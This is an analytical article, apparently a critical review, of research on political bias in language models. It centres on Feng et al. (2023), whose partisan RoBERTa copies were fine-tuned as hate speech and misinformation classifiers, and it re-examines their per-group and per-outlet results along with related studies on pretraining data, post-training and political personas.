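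Kamal and colleagues' training was also much lighter than continued pretraining. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added numbers, for two to four epochs, while Feng and colleagues trained for up to 20. Learning to label film reviews or solve equations may also change how a chat model responds to a multiple-choice question, which would move its score without any political change. Random variation between training runs might matter too. Kamal and colleagues retrained their models on the scientific papers with different random seeds, but the comparison they present covers the quality of the summaries, not the PCT scores.

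The study shows that the original RoBERTa is the wrong baseline, but it doesn't refute the 2023 finding that left and right text move a model in different directions. A better baseline is the copy trained on non-political Reddit posts, which had the same kind of extra training on the same kind of writing. The difference between that copy and the left-leaning one is a fairer estimate of the effect of the political content. Feng and colleagues plotted the copies trained on centre text alongside the others, but in their discussion they measured the shifts from the original model.

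Even without that baseline, comparing the left and right copies partly separates the effect of partisan content from any general effect of extra training on Reddit posts, which should have moved both copies' scores the same way. The small shifts are still hard to interpret, since training on mathematics problems and film reviews can cause shifts of the same size.

### Where a chatbot's leaning comes from

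The experiment shows that training on partisan text can change a model's score. It doesn't show that the original pretraining text produced the model's starting score, and it is even weaker evidence about chatbots, which also go through post-training.

Several researchers attribute chatbots' political lean to post-training. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, review earlier studies, including work by Shibani Santurkar and David Rozado, and report that models trained to follow instructions tend to lean further left than their base models, which have only been pretrained. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, draws on some of the same work to argue that developers introduce the lean when they train models to be harmless and honest. He argues that avoiding harm and discrimination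 is closer to progressive morality than to conservative morality, which also values loyalty, authority and tradition, and that honesty about climate change or vaccines puts a model at odds with parts of the right.

His argument gives a reason post-training might push models left, but "inevitability" is too strong. Rozado's *new results of state of the art llms* found that leading chatbots still scored left of centre on political tests, but Grok-3 was closer to the centre on average, so the size of the lean varies by developer.

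The comparison with base models is also less clear than it looks. Base models are bad at following instructions, and partly random answers pull a score towards the centre. A base model could therefore have the same lean as the finished chatbot but show less of it on a questionnaire.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose developers had published it. They took large random samples, left out code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

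Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. To compare the data with the models, the researchers measured the stance of both on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with negated and reversed versions that guard against a habit of agreeing. They then calculated the correlation across the eight issues, where 1 would be a perfect match:

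| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example replies (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 4.46 | 0.93 |

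The classifiers were language models and could have been politically biased themselves. But in validation they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than measured. The team also separately counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in the three pretraining datasets where this was possible, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

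The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished chatbot on all eight issues, but less strongly. This is evidence that post-training doesn't create the lean from nothing. Post-training may still strengthen it, because the political documents in its data are a more lopsided mix, though they make up a smaller share (about 2.5%, against 5.4% in pretraining).

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each uses only eight points, and the Pythia result isn't statistically significant. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2 would therefore probably match OLMo 3's training text nearly as well as its own, so a high correlation can't show that a model got its views from its own data. Ceron and colleagues say their results are associative and don't show that changing the data would change the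 model.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model took sides, but not always the same one. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". After post-training, the model answered political prompts with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments, rather than simply moving to the left.

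Tam also measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Across 84 prompts, scores along this direction spanned 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 after post-training. The direction came from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning. On this evidence, post-training narrowed the range of political voices in the model's output but left its internal distinction between the parties in place.

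Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to pick a side when they would otherwise list both. That probably explains part of the lean, but not why larger models also rated left-libertarian politicians more favourably when they only had to judge a text's sentiment.

Pretraining and post-training probably both contribute to a model's political leaning. Pretraining teaches a model many political viewpoints, in proportions that seem to favour the left, and post-training determines which of them it normally expresses to users. Measuring each stage's contribution would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different political mixes of text, then giving them all the same post-training. Feng and colleagues instead took models that were already pretrained and trained them further on partisan text. They didn't turn these partisan copies into chatbots,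 so their experiment can't show whether the shifts would survive post-training. They fine-tuned the RoBERTa copies directly on labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation.

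## How partisan models judged hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four copies with extra training on left-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit posts, right-leaning news or right-leaning Reddit posts. They used the same labelled examples and settings for all five, so consistent differences between the classifiers should come from the extra text. They didn't fine-tune the copies trained on centrist news and non-political Reddit posts, which would have been fairer baselines than the original model.

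### The labelled examples

The hate speech examples came from a collection by Michael Yoder and colleagues that records which group each post is about. Feng and colleagues used two versions, one with 159,872 posts and one with 276,872. About 30% of the posts in each are hateful.

The misinformation set has 29,556 items, split almost evenly between true and fake. Feng and colleagues almost certainly used the dataset that Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) built from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *DeClarE*, because the counts match exactly. Feng and colleagues cite William Yang Wang's 2017 dataset, LIAR, but that can't be the source because it has only 12,836 short statements, according to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018).

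Popat and colleagues labeled each article according to the claim used to find it. They took 3,568 claims that PolitiFact had rated, reduced its six ratings to true or false, and entered each claim into a search engine. They kept the most relevant 100-word extracts from the results. A "fake" CNN article is therefore one that turned up in a search for a false claim, and it may have repeated the claim, reported it neutrally or debunked it.

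Feng and colleagues also seem to have put articles about the same claim in both the training and test sets. Their training, development and test sets contain 70%, 10% and 20% of the articles, to within one article, which suggests that they split the articles at random without grouping them by claim. There are about eight articles per claim, so most test articles would share a claim with several training articles, and a classifier could do well by recognising the claim. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8% on this task. Popat and colleagues' system, which used an older kind of neural network, correctly classified 67% of true claims and 70% of false ones. RoBERTa is a much stronger model, but the overlap may explain some of the gap.

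### Overall scores

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two classes. A hate speech filter that flagged nothing would be right on 70% of these posts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

| Version of RoBERTa | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
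| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84* |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30* | 86.51* |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34* | 89.87 | 86.01* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original model. On the smaller hate speech set, the best and worst versions differ by less than half a point. The gap is wider on misinformation, where the right-leaning copies scored 2.3 and 2.8 points below the original and no partisan copy beat it.

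Feng and colleagues conclude that the left-leaning copies generally do slightly better, which matches these numbers. They also write that the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts trails the original "greatly", but that is too strong for hate speech, where it lost 0.4 points on each set. The cause of the misinformation gap is unclear. The right-leaning Reddit copy had more training text than the left-leaning one, and extra text may make a copy lose more of what RoBERTa originally learned, whatever the text's politics.

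### Results by target group

The paper's best-known claim is that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against men and white people. The figures below are plain accuracy, in per cent.

| Target group | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
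| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latinx people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

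The results support the first half of the claim well. Both left-leaning copies were more accurate than both right-leaning copies for every group in the first seven rows except Jews, though the margin was very small for Asian people. The results don't support the second half well. For men, the right-leaning news copy was the most accurate of the four and the right-leaning Reddit copy the least. Both right-leaning copies were more accurate for white people, but only by a tiny margin. The percentages imply a test set of 1,560 posts about white people, on which the left-leaning news copy made 215 mistakes and the right-leaning news copy made 213.

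Feng and colleagues report no significance tests for these group differences. The percentages fit whole numbers of posts, so they seem to come from a single training run of each copy. Fine-tuning took only 20 to 30 minutes, so repeating the breakdown over several runs would have been quick. Outsiders can't easily do this now because they would first have to remake the partisan copies, which takes about 48 hours each. The breakdown also leaves out the original RoBERTa, so readers can't tell whether partisan training made a copy better or worse for a particular group.

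### Missed hate and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that affect people very differently. A classifier can miss a hateful post, which lowers its recall (the share of hateful posts it flags), or flag a harmless one, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful). The paper's appendix gives precision and recall for every group, but the discussion of the results doesn't use them.

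For Black targets, the right-leaning Reddit copy had the lowest accuracy of the four. It also had the highest recall, 87.4%, and the lowest precision, 76.4%. If $p$ is the share of posts that are hateful, $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the two kinds of mistake as shares of all posts are

$$\text{missed} = p(1-R), \qquad \text{false alarms} = pR\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The two must add up to the overall error rate, which gives $p \approx 0.302$ for posts about Black people. Per 1,000 posts, the mistakes are then:

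| Copy | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 46 | 54 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 39 | 62 |
| Right-leaning news | 44 | 67 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 38 | 82 |

The right-leaning Reddit copy therefore missed slightly less anti-Black hate than the others, and its lower accuracy comes entirely from false alarms. A platform using it would wrongly remove more posts about Black people, possibly including posts by Black people about their own lives. That is also unfair, but readers who hear that right-leaning models do worse on hate against Black people are likely to imagine that these models miss more of it.

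The same copy also had the highest recall for Muslims, Jews and women, and the lowest precision for every group except white people. Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger of biased filters with the example of a model that is less sensitive to abuse of women than of men, which would expose women to more toxic content. In their own results, the copy trained on left-leaning news missed the most hate against women. It caught 74.5%, while the right-leaning Reddit copy caught 79.9%.

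A copy that flags posts more readily will usually have higher recall and lower precision, and developers can partly correct this by raising the score required to flag a post. That probably wouldn't remove the whole difference here, because the left-leaning Reddit copy caught nearly as much anti-Black hate as the right-leaning one but raised about 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 posts.

One of the paper's two hate speech examples is less typical of the results than the other. In it, both right-leaning copies missed a post attacking "race mixing" with Asian people, which the left-leaning copies caught. But across all the posts about Asian people, the four copies' recall was nearly the same, between 87.0% and 88.1%. The more typical example is a joke about priests abusing children, labelled as hate against Christians, which only the right-leaning copies flagged. Of 355 hateful posts about Christians,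 the right-leaning copies caught 290 and 282, and each left-leaning copy caught 263. This is the best evidence in the paper that a copy can be better at detecting hate against a group associated with its own side.

### Results by news outlet

For misinformation, Feng and colleagues say that left-leaning models are stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN and the New York Times, and that right-leaning models do the opposite. They report percentages for each outlet without saying how many articles they are based on, but only certain article counts fit the reported accuracy, precision and recall. For National Review, for example, the accuracy figures are 96.30% and 92.59%, or 26 and 25 out of 27, so the best and worst models differ by one article.

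| Outlet | Test articles | Errors: left news | Errors: left Reddit | Errors: right news | Errors: right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 185 | 23 | 28 | 20 | 17 |
| New York Times | 158 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| Huffington Post | 142 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| NPR | 77 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Guardian | 45 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fox News | 87 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Breitbart | 46 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Washington Times | 34 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
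| Washington Examiner | 28 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| National Review | 27 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both left-leaning copies made more errors than either right-leaning copy on only two outlets, CNN and the New York Times, the two the paper names. None of the right-leaning outlets shows the reverse pattern clearly. On Breitbart, the best and worst copies were both left-leaning.

The totals across outlets show a faint trend in the direction the paper describes. On the five left-leaning outlets, the left-leaning copies were wrong in 13.1% of their judgements and the right-leaning copies in 11.4%. On the five right-leaning outlets, the figures were 9.5% and 10.8%. With so few articles, gaps of this size could easily be chance. There is also no sign that either side was stricter, since the two groups of copies labelled almost the same number of articles fake. They differed by 12 out of 1,214 judgements on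 left-leaning outlets and 2 out of 444 on right-leaning ones.

Only 829 of the 5,911 test articles come from the ten outlets. The right-leaning Reddit copy was the most accurate of the four on these 829 but the least accurate on the whole test set, so its low overall accuracy must come mostly from articles from other outlets.

Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the labels describe claims and it can be unclear which claim a label refers to. One of the paper's examples is an extract about Donald Trump's claim that crime was at record levels. The right-leaning copies labelled it true, and Feng and colleagues count this as an error that reveals a double standard. But the extract describes Trump as "seizing upon increases in isolated cases", which reads like an article disputing the claim. Labelling that article true is defensible and doesn't imply that Trump's claim is true.

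### Two proposed remedies

One remedy in the paper is a *partisan ensemble*, which combines the judgements of copies with different leanings:

| Classifier | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Best single partisan copy | 88.78 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Partisan ensemble | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

The ensemble gained 1.4 to 2.3 points over the best single partisan copy. Feng and colleagues credit the mix of political perspectives, but combining almost any separately trained classifiers improves accuracy, because some of their mistakes cancel out. If three classifiers were each right 88.6% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, so the partisan copies must have mostly made mistakes on the same items. To show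 that the political mix helped, Feng and colleagues would need their ensemble to beat one made of several ordinary RoBERTa classifiers, and they don't make that comparison.

The paper also gives only overall scores for the ensemble. It offers the method as a way to reduce unfairness between groups but doesn't report whether the differences between groups shrank. The authors acknowledge that the ensemble takes more computing power and may need people to settle disagreements between the models.

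Their other suggestion, *strategic pretraining*, is to choose extra training text that suits the task. For example, developers could improve a model's detection of hate from white supremacist groups by training it further on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, and their results give it little support. The right-leaning Reddit copy caught the most hate against both Black people and Jews, though with many false alarms. The paper also cites the New York Times as an outlet whose errors a right-leaning model detects better, but each right-leaning copy made only one fewer mistake on that outlet than the left-leaning news copy.

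### Whether a model's bias carries over to its tasks

Before this paper, researchers had questioned whether bias in a pretrained model predicts bias in the systems built on it. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in 2021 that bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that many systems start from, had no reliable relationship with bias in the finished systems. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in the final classifier, which depended more on the fine-tuning data.

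In Feng et al. (2023), left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest reported shift in political score, yet the resulting classifier differed from the original by 0.04 points on the smaller hate speech set. All four partisan copies missed 18–29% of the hate against women, men, Christians and white people, but only 11–17% of the hate against the other six groups. Those gaps must come from something the copies share, such as the fine-tuning data. Partisan text had some effect, most visibly in the false alarms of the right-leaning Reddit copy, but it mattered less than which group a post was about.

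In 2026, Debevc and colleagues tested eight chat models on the same hate speech data. The models classified 13,320 posts, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones for each of the ten groups, either in a political role or without one. Roles that moved a model's Political Compass score by several points had modest effects on its hate speech judgements. The choice of role, its wording and the surrounding context each produced a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14 in the estimated probability of hate. These figures pool all ten groups, so they could understate the effect of a role that made a model stricter about one group and more lenient about another.

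Performance again differed clearly by target group. With no role assigned, the models were best at separating hateful from harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people, averaging 0.69 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were worst on posts about women, averaging 0.57.

This experiment doesn't directly test the 2023 finding, because giving a model a role is very different from training it on partisan text. A role is an instruction that leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged, and it can change the opinions the model expresses while having little effect on whether it labels a post hateful. Continued pretraining changes those numbers, and fine-tuning then builds on the changed model. The later models also weren't fine-tuned on labelled hate speech, so a role could affect their answers more.

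Post-training may also limit how much a persona affects a model's judgments. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" models, which had minimal safety training, as hate speech detectors under political personas. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas affected their judgments less.
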